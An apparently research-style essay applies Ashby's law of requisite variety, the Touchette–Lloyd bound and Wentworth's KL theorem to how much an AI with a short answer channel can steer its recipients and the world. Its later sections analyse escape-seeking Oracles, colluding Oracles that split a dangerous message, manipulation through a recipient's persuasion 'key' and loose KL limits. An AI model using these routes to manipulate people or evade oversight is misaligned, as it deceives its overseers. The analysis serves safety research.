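R can always get outcome a by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. If R had to play the same column every time, all three outcomes would occur.

In this table no column contains the same outcome twice. For any such table, Ashby proved that the number of different outcomes is at least the number of rows divided by the number of columns. To hold the outcome constant, R must move to a new column for each new row, and when the columns run out it has to accept a new outcome. Nine disturbances and three responses therefore give at least three outcomes. Ashby called the number of possibilities "variety" and usually took its logarithm, which turns the division into a subtraction:

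variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses.

This is the law of requisite variety. A regulator can cancel only as much variety as it has in its own responses.

Ashby also allowed for tables that absorb some of the disturbance by themselves. If an outcome can appear up to m times in a column, the lower limit on the variety of outcomes falls by a further log m. This equals the open-loop maximum, Δmax = log₂ m, of a deterministic system with finitely many states.

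The resemblance is closer still in the version of the law that uses entropy. With E for the outcome and K for what the table absorbs, Ashby's proof leads to

H(D) − H(E) ≤ K + [H(R) − H(R|D)].

The bracketed term is the mutual information between the disturbance and the response, so this is the Touchette–Lloyd inequality with different symbols. Ashby stated the law for the best case, in which the disturbance fully determines the response and the bracketed term becomes H(R). He also took K as given. Touchette and Lloyd, who cite his book, showed that the best uninformed action over all starting distributions always gives a valid K, and worked out when a controller reaches the limit.

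Ashby added a third party, C, to his model, who decides which outcome R should aim for. In the table above, R can force b or c as easily as a, so R can deliver whichever one C names, no matter what D does. Ashby concluded that perfect regulation by R makes complete control by C possible. C does not need to know anything about the disturbances. The AI in the 1,024-state model has the same role as C when it names a region. Its control over the outcome depends on a recipient that is both competent and obedient, and a more competent recipient gives it more control.

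An exercise in the book separates the two flows of information. C is to determine the outcome at 20 bits per second. The disturbance produces 5 bits per second, but the system absorbs part of it, so the outcome varies at only 2 bits per second when R is held constant. By the law, R needs at least 2 bits per second of side information from the disturbance and at least 20 from C, so it must pass on at least 22.

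The law does not account for scale. *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (2022) describes it as necessary but not sufficient for coping with an environment, because a system also needs enough variety at each scale of action. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) adds that a regulator capable of a large-scale response can counter large-scale changes using only a coarse description of its surroundings. One digit is a coarse description of a water network, but it is enough to choose which quarter to shut off. An authority that could only shut off whole quarters would stop the poison from spreading but could not mend the pipe.

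### What Ashby thought could be amplified

The law seems to rule out amplification. Ashby insisted that a regulator's capacity to regulate can't exceed its capacity as a communication channel, so Hitler's control over Germany, so far as it consisted of regulation, amounted to "just 1 man-power". Ashby admitted that the claim was untested and thought its chief virtue was that it was exact.

He gave a similar example of a general facing an enemy with ten divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. The general has ten signallers, who each send 60 letters a minute, at two bits a letter, for eight hours. Together they send 576,000 bits a day, against the enemy's 10 million. Dictating orders at 500 bits a minute for twelve hours gives only 360,000. The general can't counter every move through these channels, however brilliant the orders. If the officers in the field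 can observe the enemy and act on what they see, their observations add to the total without going through headquarters.

Ashby called such additions supplementation, and he compared regulation with power. A crane driver moves a lever with very little force and lifts a locomotive. Energy is conserved at both the lever and the hook, but the lifting draws on coal or oil that the driver didn't supply. The crane's designer sees no amplification, because no more energy comes out than went in from all sources, but for someone who has to load a ship the amplification is real. Ashby thought both were right. Both sides can also be seen as right in the LessWrong dispute over whether one bit can unlock a great deal of optimisation, in which the commenter took the designer's view.

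Ashby argues that the law of requisite variety, like the conservation of energy, forbids direct magnification but permits supplementation. In his plainest example, the mains voltage supplying someone's electrical apparatus fluctuates hundreds of times a second, much too fast for a person to correct. The owner can choose a television, a mains stabiliser or a frequency changer from a catalogue. Choosing the stabiliser from these three takes 1.58 bits, and it then corrects the voltage all year. The owner still has only three choices leading to three outcomes, so the selection limit applies to the owner as it does to the AI.

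A second example has numbers that we can put into the joint inequality. A water bath needs its temperature raised or lowered 100 times a day, or 36,500 one-bit corrections a year. Ashby supposed that building a thermostat takes 1,000 bits of selection. The thermostat then makes all the corrections, so over a year it amplifies that selection about 36 times.

If we treat the year's disturbances as the initial state, with 36,500 bits, and assume that heating and cooling only shift the temperature, then Δphys = 0. The thermometer supplies the 36,500 bits and the design supplies k = 1,000, so the limit is 37,500 bits. The design's 1,000 bits specify a device that measures the disturbances as they come, and contain no information about which ones will come. Over ten years the ratio would be 365, and it grows without limit as long as the bath keeps running. An AI that gave the design in one answer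 and never answered again could use the same arrangement.

Ashby uses his third example to explain where the supplement comes from. Twenty men can't keep 2,000 rooms at a constant temperature and humidity by working the controls themselves, but as mechanics they may be able to maintain 2,000 air-conditioners that do. Ashby credits the people who designed and built the machines, and the air in each room, which acts on the conditioner directly without "using the mechanic as a channel". The second source is I(X;S), but the first has no exact counterpart in the inequality. The designers and builders had already fixed which operations are now available and which response follows each reading.

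Ashby saw no reason to stop at two levels. A regulator can build another regulator with more capacity than its own. He thought this happened in mammals, whose genes shape a brain that then learns far more from its surroundings than the genes could have specified. In the joint inequality, Δphys and I(X;S) are therefore fixed for one round of answer and action, but they can change over later rounds. For example, an answer that leads the water authority to install better sensors raises the limit for every later answer of the same length.

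### Selection, and the intelligence amplifier

Selection is counted the same way. Ashby observed that several selectors can share a choice, as when a husband sets a price limit for a car, his wife narrows the field to two, and a coin toss decides. The total selection can't exceed the sum of their contributions, a limit he called absolute, whatever the method. Picking one card from a pack takes 5.7 bits, so a 2-bit selection followed by a 3-bit one leaves at least 0.7 bits.

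A large share need not take long. Ashby imagined looking for one particular atom among the 10^73 or so in the visible universe. Examining a million atoms a second would take more than 10^57 centuries. Asking which half of the remaining atoms contains the right one, at one question a second, would take just over four minutes. The crews' eight tests in a quarter with 256 sections use the same method on a smaller scale.

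The method works only if the world divides into groups that can be dealt with separately. Ashby's example is a machine with 50 inputs, each with 25 possible settings, which gives about 10^70 combinations. If each input affects only its own part of the machine, the parts can be set one at a time in at most 1,250 trials, but if every input affects every part, there may be no shortcut. How much a recipient can add to a short answer therefore depends partly on the world's structure, which rules about answers can't change.

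Ashby argued that solving a problem is largely a matter of selecting the right item from a set of possibilities, so if selection can be amplified, intellectual power can be too. He developed the idea in "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier", a chapter of *Automata Studies*, also from 1956. TIME's *Intelligence Amplifier* reported that he compared such an amplifier to a bulldozer, whose engine amplifies the driver's muscles, and quoted his remark that "any random sequence, if long enough, will contain all the answers."

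The whole task is then to find the answers in such a sequence. According to Krippendorff's *Intelligence Amplification*, Ashby's design typically has one system that generates alternatives and another that selects among them by a criterion set from outside. The two exchange information until an alternative meets the criterion. The designer contributes intelligence by choosing the criterion and building the machine, and doesn't need to know what the alternatives are.

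An AI with a short answer channel could set the criterion. Suppose a laboratory automatically makes random compounds and has four tests, each of which one compound in a million passes. The AI picks a test with a two-bit answer, and the laboratory makes compounds until one passes that test, which takes a million attempts on average. Yudkowsky's measure would give the result about 20 bits. The AI has never seen a list of compounds, and its two bits decided only which of the four kinds of compound the laboratory would find.

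## When the recipient's decision is the controlled system

The argument under test also says that the bound limits the AI's control of the recipient's decision. To check this, we need a state before the answer and a state after it. The natural choices are D₀, the decision the recipient would have made without the answer, and D, the decision they actually make. With these in place of X and X′, the theorem becomes

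H(D₀) − H(D) ≤ Δmax + I(D₀;M).

Suppose the water authority must hire one of eight contractors to replace its oldest mains. To an outsider who knows nothing about the manager's leanings, all eight are equally likely, so H(D₀) is 3 bits. Nobody can observe D₀ once the manager has read the answer, but she could write down her choice beforehand and seal it in an envelope.

### One message that always persuades

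The AI tells her that only contractor 5 has valid insurance, and it would send the same sentence whatever she was planning. She believes it and hires contractor 5. Her decision had eight equally likely outcomes and now has one, so its entropy has fallen by 3 bits. The message never varies, so it has no entropy and carries no information about anything.

The theorem allows a fixed answer to merge eight starting decisions into one, because such an answer gives Δmax = log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and 3 ≤ 3 + 0. A limit of one bit of control over the decision for each bit in the answer would rule this out. Δmax measures how far a single message can move the recipient. It is zero for someone who ignores the AI and 3 bits for someone the AI can talk out of any plan. Longer answers may well be more persuasive, and adding to the list of possible answers can raise Δmax but not lower it. The theorem doesn't quantify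 either effect. So the literal claim about decisions fails for the same reason as the hope about the world.

*Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026), a working draft on agents that observe and act through limited interfaces, uses the term "overwrite control" for influence that needs no knowledge of the starting state. An agent can predict something perfectly either by finding out the hidden facts that determine it or by overwriting it with a value of the agent's choosing. Csaky proves that an agent can have any number of bits of control while learning nothing about the hidden state, or can identify the hidden state exactly and control nothing. In one of the draft's examples, a language agent makes a user's later answers predictable by forcing the user into a narrow protocol, without working out what the user wants.

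Entropy reduction is also a poor measure of what a good adviser does. In the original water case, a manager who doesn't know where the fault is might pick one of the four plans at random, so H(D₀) is 2 bits. The AI names the right quarter each time and she follows its advice. Over many faults, she still chooses each plan equally often, so H(D) is also 2 bits. The AI has determined every decision and made each one correct without reducing their entropy, whereas an AI that always replied with a 1 would remove both bits.

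### At most 2^k decisions

A short answer limits how many decisions the AI can choose among. If the recipient's plans, side information and habits are fixed and nothing happens by chance, a k-bit answer can lead to at most 2^k different decisions. With two-bit answers, the AI can steer the recipient to at most four of the eight contractors on any given day, though which four may change from day to day.

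In terms of information, the limit is

I(M;D) ≤ H(M) ≤ k.

This follows from the theory of communication channels. A channel's capacity is the largest mutual information between its input and output over all input distributions, so a channel with 2^k possible inputs has a capacity of at most k bits. The proof uses no baseline, starting state or reduction in entropy, so it doesn't depend on the Touchette–Lloyd inequality. In the deterministic version, which Csaky states, a controller with capacity C can bring about at most 2^C final values once the initial state, the laws and any noise are fixed.

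Touchette and Lloyd call a system perfectly controllable from a given starting state if, for every final state, some setting of the controller leads there with certainty. For the choice of contractor to be perfectly controllable, the AI needs at least eight possible answers, or 3 bits.

Using I(M;D) to measure influence requires care. The table compares three AIs advising a manager who always hires the contractor the AI names. The last column gives the mutual information between answer and decision for someone who already knows D₀.

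| What the AI does | Entropy removed (bits) | I(D₀;M) | I(M;D) | I(M;D\|D₀) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always names contractor 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Names one of the eight at random | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Names whichever contractor she had already chosen | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The flattering AI in the bottom row has 3 bits of mutual information with the decision but no influence on it. Conditioning on D₀ removes those 3 bits, and the conditional mutual information can't exceed k either.

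The top two rows are opposites, and the exact form of the theorem explains why. If the AI knows nothing about D₀, then

[H(D₀) − H(D)] + I(M;D) = H(D₀) − H(D|M).

The right side is the entropy that each message removes on its own, averaged over the messages, which is 3 bits for this manager. An AI can use each bit either to make her decisions uniform or to choose between decisions, but not both.

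The zeros in the top row could mislead a safety inspector. An AI that strongly prefers contractor 5 will name contractor 5 every time, and its records will look like those of a machine that can print only one sentence. The AI's capacity depends on the answers it could have sent, so an inspector should count the permitted answers, which gives k, and not rely on how much past answers varied.

A recipient who sometimes ignores advice reduces the channel's capacity. If the manager follows the advice half the time, as in Oberman's model with ε = 0.5, the contractor the AI names gets the job with probability 0.5625 and each of the others with probability 0.0625. The entropy of her decision, given the answer, is 2.22 bits. An AI that doesn't know her plans and names all eight equally often therefore gets only 0.78 bits of selection from a three-bit answer. If it always named contractor 5, it would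 remove 0.78 bits of entropy.

Knowing the recipient well does not lift the limit. Let G be the decision the AI wants, and suppose that G is independent of D₀. The AI may know D₀ exactly and use both D₀ and G to choose its answer. Since D depends only on M, D₀ and chance,

I(G;D) ≤ I(G;M,D₀) = I(G;D₀) + I(G;M|D₀) ≤ 0 + k.

So someone who sees only the decision can learn at most k bits about the AI's goal, however much information the AI had about the person it was advising.

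### What the AI knows about the recipient

When the world was the controlled system, I(X;M) measured how closely the answer reflected the state of the pipes. The corresponding term is now I(D₀;M), which measures how closely the answer reflects what the recipient was already going to do. The two terms can be completely different. An AI with a perfect map of the network has no information about D₀ if it knows nothing about the manager's plans. An AI that has read her emails could have a great deal, even if it has never seen a pressure reading.

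How much this knowledge matters depends on how she reacts to advice. An AI can steer the manager who hires whomever it names without knowing anything about her. Suppose instead that she has to decide whether to flush the network tonight, is equally likely to go either way, and can get only two answers from the AI. "Nothing to add" leaves her decision as it was, and "you have overlooked something" makes her reverse it. She then behaves like Touchette and Lloyd's switch, with Δmax = 0. An AI that doesn't know which way she leans can't change the probability of a flush. If it guesses her leaning correctly 80% of the time, it gets the decision it wants 80% of the time and removes 0.28 bits of entropy.

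Like I(X;M), I(D₀;M) can't exceed k. But limiting the answers doesn't stop the AI from learning about the recipient, and people often reveal a lot about themselves in their questions. A manager who types "is there any reason not to hire contractor 5?" has revealed most of D₀ before the AI replies.

In a long conversation, learning about someone and steering them can compete for the same bits. Csaky considers an agent whose actions and observations are linked only through a record of at most b bits. The information that flows out as influence and the information that flows in and changes what the agent does can total at most b bits. The result doesn't cover an AI that knows its reader from another source, such as years of their published writing, because the record is then no longer the only link.

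### A recipient with a password

Each bit of knowledge about the recipient can allow many bits of control. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* starts from a question by John Wentworth, another LessWrong writer, who had conjectured that observing n more bits lets a system perform at most n more bits of optimisation. Wentworth measured optimisation by giving the system a random goal G and asking how much an observer could learn about G from the outcome. If the outcome is a decision D, this amount is I(G;D).

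In Wentworth's simplest case, one bit of observation adds one bit of optimisation, which fits the conjecture. The case works like the manager who reverses her decision when the AI raises a doubt.

Wentworth then found a counterexample, in which a channel that can carry a million bits is locked with a random 50-bit password. Each action is a guess at the password plus a million-bit message. If the guess is right, the outcome is the message, and if it is wrong, the outcome is 0. Without the password, a guess succeeds once in 2^50 attempts, so the channel carries about a billionth of a bit on average. With the password, it carries a million bits. Observing 50 bits therefore adds about a million bits of optimisation.

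A person can be guarded in a similar way. Suppose an official has 2^20 (about a million) possible courses of action, all equally likely beforehand. She will carry out any 20-bit instruction from the AI if the message also contains the right 4-bit key. The key could be a literal code, or it could be whichever of sixteen considerations she finds decisive, such as cost or the memory of a particular accident. If the key is wrong, she keeps her original decision.

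The controlled system is the official. Her state consists of her original decision and her key, with 20 + 4 = 24 bits of entropy. A blind AI sends a fixed instruction with a fixed guess at the key. The message removes 20 bits if the guess is right, which happens for one official in sixteen, and otherwise has no effect, so it removes 20/16 = 1.25 bits on average. An AI that knows the key removes 20 bits every time. The table also covers an AI that knows part of the key and guesses the rest.

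| Key bits the AI knows | Chance that the message works | Entropy removed (bits) | Touchette–Lloyd limit (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | 1.25 | 20 |
| 1 | 1/8 | 2.5 | 21 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 5 | 22 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 10 | 23 |
| 4 | 1 | 20 | 24 |

Each extra bit of knowledge doubles the effect. Knowing the whole 4-bit key adds 18.75 bits, or about 4.7 bits for each bit known. That ratio has no general ceiling, because a longer instruction behind the same key would raise it.

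The theorem still holds because its baseline covers every starting distribution, including an official whose key is certain to be 0110. A fixed message containing 0110 removes 20 bits from that start without any information. The baseline therefore already includes everything the key can unlock, and the theorem only limits what knowing the key can add to those 20 bits, which is at most 4. The informed AI falls 4 bits short of the limit of 24 because the official still has her key afterwards and the message still reveals it, which counts as waste under the theorem. The limit is therefore correct but of almost no use for working out how much an AI gains by knowing its reader.

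The selection limit also holds. By Wentworth's measure, the blind AI puts about 0.91 bits of its goal into the decision and the informed AI puts in 20 bits, both within the message length k of 24 bits. Knowledge of the recipient lets the AI use more of the channel's capacity without increasing that capacity.

The manager who believes everything and the official with one key are the two ends of a scale. If the official accepts any of t keys out of the sixteen, a blind message removes 20 × t/16 bits on average. That is 10 bits when half the keys work and 20 when they all do, which is the earlier case of the constant message. Knowledge of the recipient therefore helps an AI most when its readers are hard but not impossible to persuade. Δmax is 20 bits if at least one key works and zero if none does.

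Wariness also helps less if the AI can keep trying. If there is no penalty for a wrong key, an AI that knows nothing about the official can try all sixteen keys in turn and is certain to succeed. Banks block an account after a few failed attempts to prevent this kind of guessing.

### The lock has to be there first

*One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, by dr_s, began as an attempt to disprove Wentworth's counterexample but ends up accepting it, though only if someone or something has already arranged the world like a lock.

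The post models the whole world as a tape of N bits. Some stretches of the tape hold what the agent can observe, what it can set and what it wants to change. The laws of this world are a list of simple operations on named bits, all reversible because the basic laws of physics appear to be reversible. The smallest lock compares two bits and, if they are equal, swaps two others. Building it from a standard reversible gate takes three operations, each naming three bits. On a tape of 1,024 bits, each name takes 10 bits, so a full description of the lock takes 90 bits. The lock also uses up two "fuel" bits, which start at known values and end up looking random.

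By this count, someone who exploits a lock has to know much more than the key, because they also have to know that the lock exists and how it works. Even with a more powerful gate, which swaps two bits when two others are both 1, the rules take 40 bits for every bit unlocked, so unlocking 500 bits would take 20,000 bits of rules. But when the rules are regular, a little knowledge can unlock many bits. The instruction "Do the same for the next 499 bits" is short, and by the post's formula it cuts the 20,000 bits to 49.

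A commenter made a related objection using an online game. If the richest player's account controls a thousand bits' worth of resources, a thief with the 40-bit login seems to gain a thousand bits of control from 40 bits of information. But the login would give the thief very little control without any knowledge of the game, so that earlier knowledge should be counted too. dr_s agreed that the rules, written out in full, always take more bits than the resulting control, but doubted that this could be a strict theorem for compressed knowledge, since someone can steal an account without ever having seen the game's source code.

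The objection that a switch leaves only a choice between two prepared futures applies most clearly to the constant message. Its sender can only speak or stay silent, which is one bit of selection, however hard it was to make the manager so trusting. dr_s replied that a lock can have as many switches behind it as there are doors, so whoever holds the key can set each one separately. The official is like such a lock. The key makes her willing to listen, and the 20-bit instruction then selects among about a million actions, so the message supplies all 20 bits of selection.

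An AI that gives answers can easily meet the condition about locks. An institution that asks an AI for advice has usually already arranged to act on some of it, with a budget and staff who know the procedure. People are also regular in the way that dr_s's laws are. An AI that has learned from a lot of text how people generally respond to reasons, flattery and fear has something like the 49-bit version of the rules, and may need only a few more bits about the particular reader.

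That knowledge can go out of date. In the tape model, if the agent doesn't know a fraction u of the operations, those operations gradually scramble the bits it knows, and the number it can still rely on after t steps is proportional to e^(−ut/N). On a tape of 1,024 bits with one operation in ten unknown, half the known bits are gone after about 7,100 steps. Similarly, if an AI worked out an official's key last year, the key may now be wrong because she has changed her mind about what matters.

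### A list of safe answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke start from an assumption much like the constant message. Their Oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and wants to escape, and at least one of its possible outputs would eventually lead people to release it. Such an Oracle sends that output whatever the question. The number of bits in the output makes no difference, because a single fixed message is enough.

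A low-bandwidth Oracle is safe only if its list of permitted answers contains no harmful ones. In the most extreme version, the list is "yes" and "no", and neither answer is likely to lead to the AI's release. For a single question, safety depends on whether the list contains a harmful answer and not on its length, so even a list of a billion harmless answers would be safe.

The number of bits still matters, because it determines how many answers someone has to check. Suppose each possible answer independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous. The list of possible answers then contains a dangerous one with probability 0.0002% for one bit, 0.1% for 10 bits and 65% for 20 bits. An Oracle optimizing for escape will find a dangerous answer if there is one, so these are also the chances that it can escape. Checking every answer for one minute would take 17 hours for 10 bits and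 two years without a break for 20 bits. For lists too long to check, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest harmful message and permitting only shorter ones, though the safety of that method depends on the estimate.

A checked list doesn't stop the Oracle from influencing which answer on the list comes true. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of an Oracle asked to name the company whose shares will do best over the coming week. If investors believe the answer, they buy the shares and make it true. They think the worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome is enough to make it likely, because the Oracle is then determining the outcome more than predicting it. They recommend questions where the best answer is the same whether or not anyone hears it. In *Contest*, a post that offered prizes for good questions to put to an Oracle, Armstrong (2019)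 accepts that the answers are self-confirming but argues that a short list restricts how much manipulation is possible. This is the selection limit, and it holds, but how reassuring it is depends on the worst item on the list.

The worst item can also change from day to day. Shutting off quarter 3 of the town may be harmless on most evenings but disastrous during a large fire there. A well-informed Oracle can wait for such an evening, so a safety check has to cover each answer in every situation in which the Oracle could give it.

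Armstrong and O'Rourke also require the reward to cover only one answer at a time. An Oracle that optimized for long-term reward could send a series of answers that were each safe alone but dangerous together. For instance, it could send the official's key and her instruction in separate messages, neither of which would have any effect without the other.

Using several Oracles can bring the problem back. In their example, the operators are confident that any message of up to 5 bits (32 possible answers) is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They could ask one Oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. If they can verify the first half, reward that Oracle and shut it down before consulting the second, this is safe. If they can't judge either half until they have both, each Oracle can supply half of a dangerous 10-bit message and both can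 benefit from the result.

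## Limits that reach from the answer to the world

If an AI's answers affect the world only through the people who act on them, a short answer limits the AI's choice of effects on the world as well as its choice of decisions. The argument under test denies the limit on effects. An answer about the water network, for example, reaches the pipes only through the manager's orders and the crews' work, so for any given starting state a k-bit answer selects among at most 2^k probability distributions over final worlds. Readings, accidents and the crews' own judgement all affect the result, but the same answer in the same starting state always gives the same probabilities. An AI that randomises its answers can also produce mixtures of those distributions, but nothing else.

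The limit applies to each starting state separately. With four answers and 1,024 states, there are 4^1,024 rules for matching answers to states, and an AI that knows the state can follow any of them. But in any given state it has only four options. Someone who sees only the final world can therefore learn at most k bits about the AI's goal, if the goal is independent of the starting state.

### How information fades on the way to the world

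The data-processing inequality expresses the same limit in bits. Suppose A influences B, B influences C, and C depends on A only through B. Then C can't tell us more about A than B does:

I(A;C) ≤ I(A;B).

The proof splits the information that B and C jointly hold about A in two ways:

I(A;B) + I(A;C|B) = I(A;C) + I(A;B|C).

The second term on the left is zero, because C adds no information about A for someone who already knows B. The last term on the right can't be negative, so the inequality follows.

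Bania applies this to a controller's input, where it means that no calculation can extract more information about a system than the measurements contain. For an AI that gives answers, we can apply it to the output:

I(M;W|X) ≤ I(M;D|X) ≤ k.

Each unreliable step loses some of the bits. Suppose the manager orders the plan matching the AI's digit nine times out of ten and otherwise picks one of the other three at random, and the crews carry out her orders with the same reliability. If the AI uses its four digits equally often, 1.37 of its 2 bits reach the order and 1.01 reach the work.

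The condition on X is essential. Suppose the AI correctly names the faulty quarter, but the manager ignores the answer and leaves the fault in place. The answer then has 2 bits of mutual information with the final world, because both reflect the same fault, but none with the decision. Once the fault is known, the answer provides no further information about what happened. X therefore has to include everything that influences the answer and also affects the result by another path.

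The decision also has to include every effect the answer has on people. If the authority publishes the AI's digit and worried residents of quarter 3 start opening hydrants, the answer affects the pipes without going through the manager. The cap of k bits still holds, but only because it counts possible answers. To apply the inequality, we would have to treat the residents as recipients too.

### Bits of optimisation over a distance

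John Wentworth, whose conjecture about observation led to the password example, proved a related theorem in 2022. The theorem compares the world as the AI leaves it with a reference world.

Wentworth treats optimisation as narrowing down possibilities. A marble could be in any of 16 slots in a box. Someone tips the box on its side and shakes it, and the marble ends up in one of the four slots at the bottom. That halves the possibilities twice, so it counts as two bits of optimisation. The general measure is relative entropy, or KL divergence. If an outcome has probability p(x) with the optimiser and q(x) in the reference case, the relative entropy is

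KL = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)].

For the marble, each of the four slots has probability 1/4 instead of 1/16, a ratio of 4, which gives 2 bits.

The theorem is that an optimiser can't move anything far away further from its reference distribution, in bits, than it moves its own direct output. "Far away" includes the future. For an AI that gives answers, the direct output is M and the distant thing is W. Let KL(M) and KL(W) be their relative entropies from the reference. The chain rule splits the relative entropy of the pair:

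KL(M,W) = KL(M) + KL(W|M).

The last term is zero, because the world responds to a given answer in the same way in both cases and only the choice of answer differs. The chain rule also works in the other order:

KL(M,W) = KL(W) + KL(M|W).

Relative entropy is never negative, so KL(M,W) is at least KL(W). Putting the two lines together gives

KL(W) ≤ KL(M).

An answer's effects can still grow large. A reader of Wentworth's post imagined sending a remote server a few lines of code, enough to start a superintelligence that reshapes the world. By this measure, the sender has done little optimisation despite the large effect, because the distance from a random sequence of the same length can't exceed the number of bits in the code. Wentworth agreed but added that the sender would need more bits to choose what the superintelligence aims for.

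Another commenter recognised the theorem as a version of the second law of thermodynamics in a standard textbook on information theory. If the reference distribution is uniform at every stage, a fall in relative entropy is the same as a rise in entropy.

The same commenter found that the proof needs an unstated assumption that no later stage influences an earlier one. Wentworth's diagram has arrows that run from later stages back to earlier ones. Suppose the evening newspaper reports only that crews worked on the pipes, whichever digit the AI sent. The newspaper is then zero bits from its reference. An analyst who placed it between the answer and the network would conclude that the AI had no influence on the network, even if the AI had decided which quarter lost its supply. Wentworth replied that the direction of the arrows shouldn't matter, but the newspaper is a counterexample. The commenter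 suggested requiring everything in each stage to come after everything in the stage before.

In a conversation, the manager makes some decisions before the AI has given all its answers, so the first stage has to include the whole exchange. Only the AI's turns have different probabilities from the reference, and the bits from those turns add up. If the reference is random answers, ten two-bit answers can move the world up to 20 bits from it.

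An AI that knows the starting state needs another correction. With the recipient who blindly shifts the world around a circle, a well-informed AI uses all four answers equally often, just as a random one would, so KL(M) = 0. But it always brings the world into the first quarter of the circle, which is 2 bits from the even distribution that random answers would leave. The theorem seems to fail because the answer now reveals something about X, so the world no longer follows a given answer with the same odds as before. The remedy is to put X and M together in the first stage. If the reference answers are independent of X, the limit becomes

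KL(W) ≤ KL(M) + I(X;M),

which is 0 + 2 in this case. The second term is the information term from the Touchette–Lloyd bound. If the reference gives all 2^k answers equal probability, the right-hand side can never exceed k.

Another practical condition is that the recipient responds to each answer in the same way in both cases. A manager who knew that the digits were random would ignore them, so in the reference world someone has secretly replaced the AI with a random number generator.

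### Which reference to use

The distance in bits between the final world and the reference depends heavily on which reference is chosen. In the 1,024-state model, an able recipient moves the world into whichever of four regions the AI names, and each region has four states. If the AI always answers 1, the final world is spread over 4 states. If the reference is an AI that picks among the four answers at random, the reference world is spread over 16 states, and the distance is 2 bits. If the reference is a world with no answer, all 1,024 states are still equally likely in it, and the distance is 8 bits.

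The theorem allows those 8 bits only because its limit is infinite. If the channel is always silent in the reference case, an answer of 1 has probability zero there, and the formula divides by zero. The table includes two reference cases in between, and silence always leaves the world unchanged.

| Reference case | Distance of the answer (bits) | Distance of the final world (bits) |
|---|---|---|
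| One of the four answers at random | 2 | 2 |
| Silence or one of the four answers, all equally likely | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| Answer 1 one day in 1,000, otherwise silence | 9.97 | 7.67 |
| Silence every day | infinite | 8 |

The same AI, giving the same answer to the same recipient, can therefore score anywhere from 2 bits to infinity when measured at the answer, and from 2 to 8 bits when measured in the world. The larger figures for the world include the recipient's work, because the recipient does nothing without an answer.

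Readers of Wentworth's post ran into this problem with an online game. One supposed that the game accepts 10,000 yes-or-no inputs a second and that the player has an hour, or 36 million inputs. The reader concluded that any spectacle the player wants to cause must already have a probability of at least 1 in 2^36,000,000. Another pointed out that this assumes random key presses as the reference. When a player walks away, the game receives no input, and with that as the reference the limit is infinite. Wentworth agreed that the reference should be roughly what would happen without the optimiser but left open what exactly that is. One suggestion was an "instinctual" player who presses keys in typical patterns without trying to achieve anything.

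Relative entropy also depends on the order of comparison. An AI that always answers 1 is 2 bits from one that answers at random, but the distance in the other direction is infinite. Relative entropy can also be large without any narrowing. A town where the AI always answers 1 is infinitely far from one where it always answers 2, though the AI is equally predictable in both.

Although artificial, the random reference gives a limit that a safety inspector could use. A random k-bit answer matches any particular answer with probability 1/2^k, whatever the starting state. So if an event has probability p when the answers are random, no AI can raise that probability above 2^k × p, however much it knows. Suppose random two-bit answers would cut off a hospital during an emergency on one day in 10,000. An AI trying to cause this, even with complete knowledge of the town, could do so on at most four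 days in 10,000. The limit applies to events in the world, however much machinery the authority has. With 20-bit answers the multiplier is about a million, so the limit offers little protection.

A reference based on what a trusted person would do, rather than on random answers, can still leave room for harmful answers. Developers of language models commonly use one in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. They penalise the model for moving too far, in relative entropy, from a base model that only predicts text. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* shows that this constraint does not reliably control an advanced agent if the base model is a Bayesian prediction of a trusted policy. The third row of the table suggests how a limit in bits can be too loose when a cautious predictor leaves some probability for behaviour it has never seen. If the predictor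 gives a harmful answer one chance in 1,000, an AI that always sends that answer is only 9.97 bits from the reference.

### One bit between war and peace

Suppose a head of government asks an AI whether a radar track is an incoming missile, and will launch a counter-attack if it says "yes" and wait if it says "no". Suppose a parish council asks it whether to paint a bus shelter green, and will do as it says. Compared with a coin toss, an AI that always says yes scores 1 bit in both cases, although the first answer leads to war and the second to a green bus shelter. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* lists the US nuclear codes as an example of a small piece of knowledge with disproportionate effects.

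Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation doesn't distinguish between the two questions either. The score in *Measuring Optimization Power* depends on the order of the outcomes, not on how much better one is than another. Achieving peace rather than an equally likely war scores one bit, the same as getting the preferred of two equally likely colours for a bus shelter.

The limit of 2^k × p extends from probabilities to expected harm, as long as harm can't be negative. If a launch would kill 10 million people, a coin toss between yes and no would kill 5 million on average. A one-bit answer can at most double that to 10 million, so the limit is exact here but gives no protection. A short answer channel protects people only if random answers would already do little harm.

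Readers commenting on the LessWrong walkthrough of the proof found that the Touchette–Lloyd theorem remains true but becomes trivial when expected utility replaces entropy. Expected utility is linear, so the average improvement under any policy is a weighted average of the improvements for individual pairs of starting state and action. The average can't exceed the largest of these, and an uninformed controller achieves the largest if it begins in the right state and always takes the right action. The baseline covers every starting distribution, including that one, so no informed controller can do better than the baseline, and the bound holds without the information term.

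In the water case, the baseline includes a fault that is certain to be in quarter 1 and an AI that always answers 1, which restores clean water to 60,000 people, the most any AI can reach. The useful comparison is with a fixed digit from the actual start, which succeeds one day in four and so helps 15,000 people on average. Two correct bits help another 45,000 people, or another 45 in a village of 60. One commenter tried and failed to find an elegant general theorem for a fixed start. Entropy avoids the problem because it isn't linear, so mixing several perfectly predictable outcomes can give an unpredictable one.

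Bania proves a general bound for a fixed start that covers controllers that act many times. Compared with the best uninformed strategy, a controller can reduce the cost by at most ρ(I), where I is the mutual information between its actions and the system's behaviour, and ρ is a function that never decreases and starts at zero. Under stronger conditions, the reduction is at most a constant times I. But ρ is defined as the largest reduction possible with that much information, so it has to be worked out from the details of each case, and it differs greatly between cases such as missiles and bus shelters. Lozano-Durán and Arranz note that Delvenne and Sandberg have also extended Touchette and Lloyd's analysis to convex cost functions.

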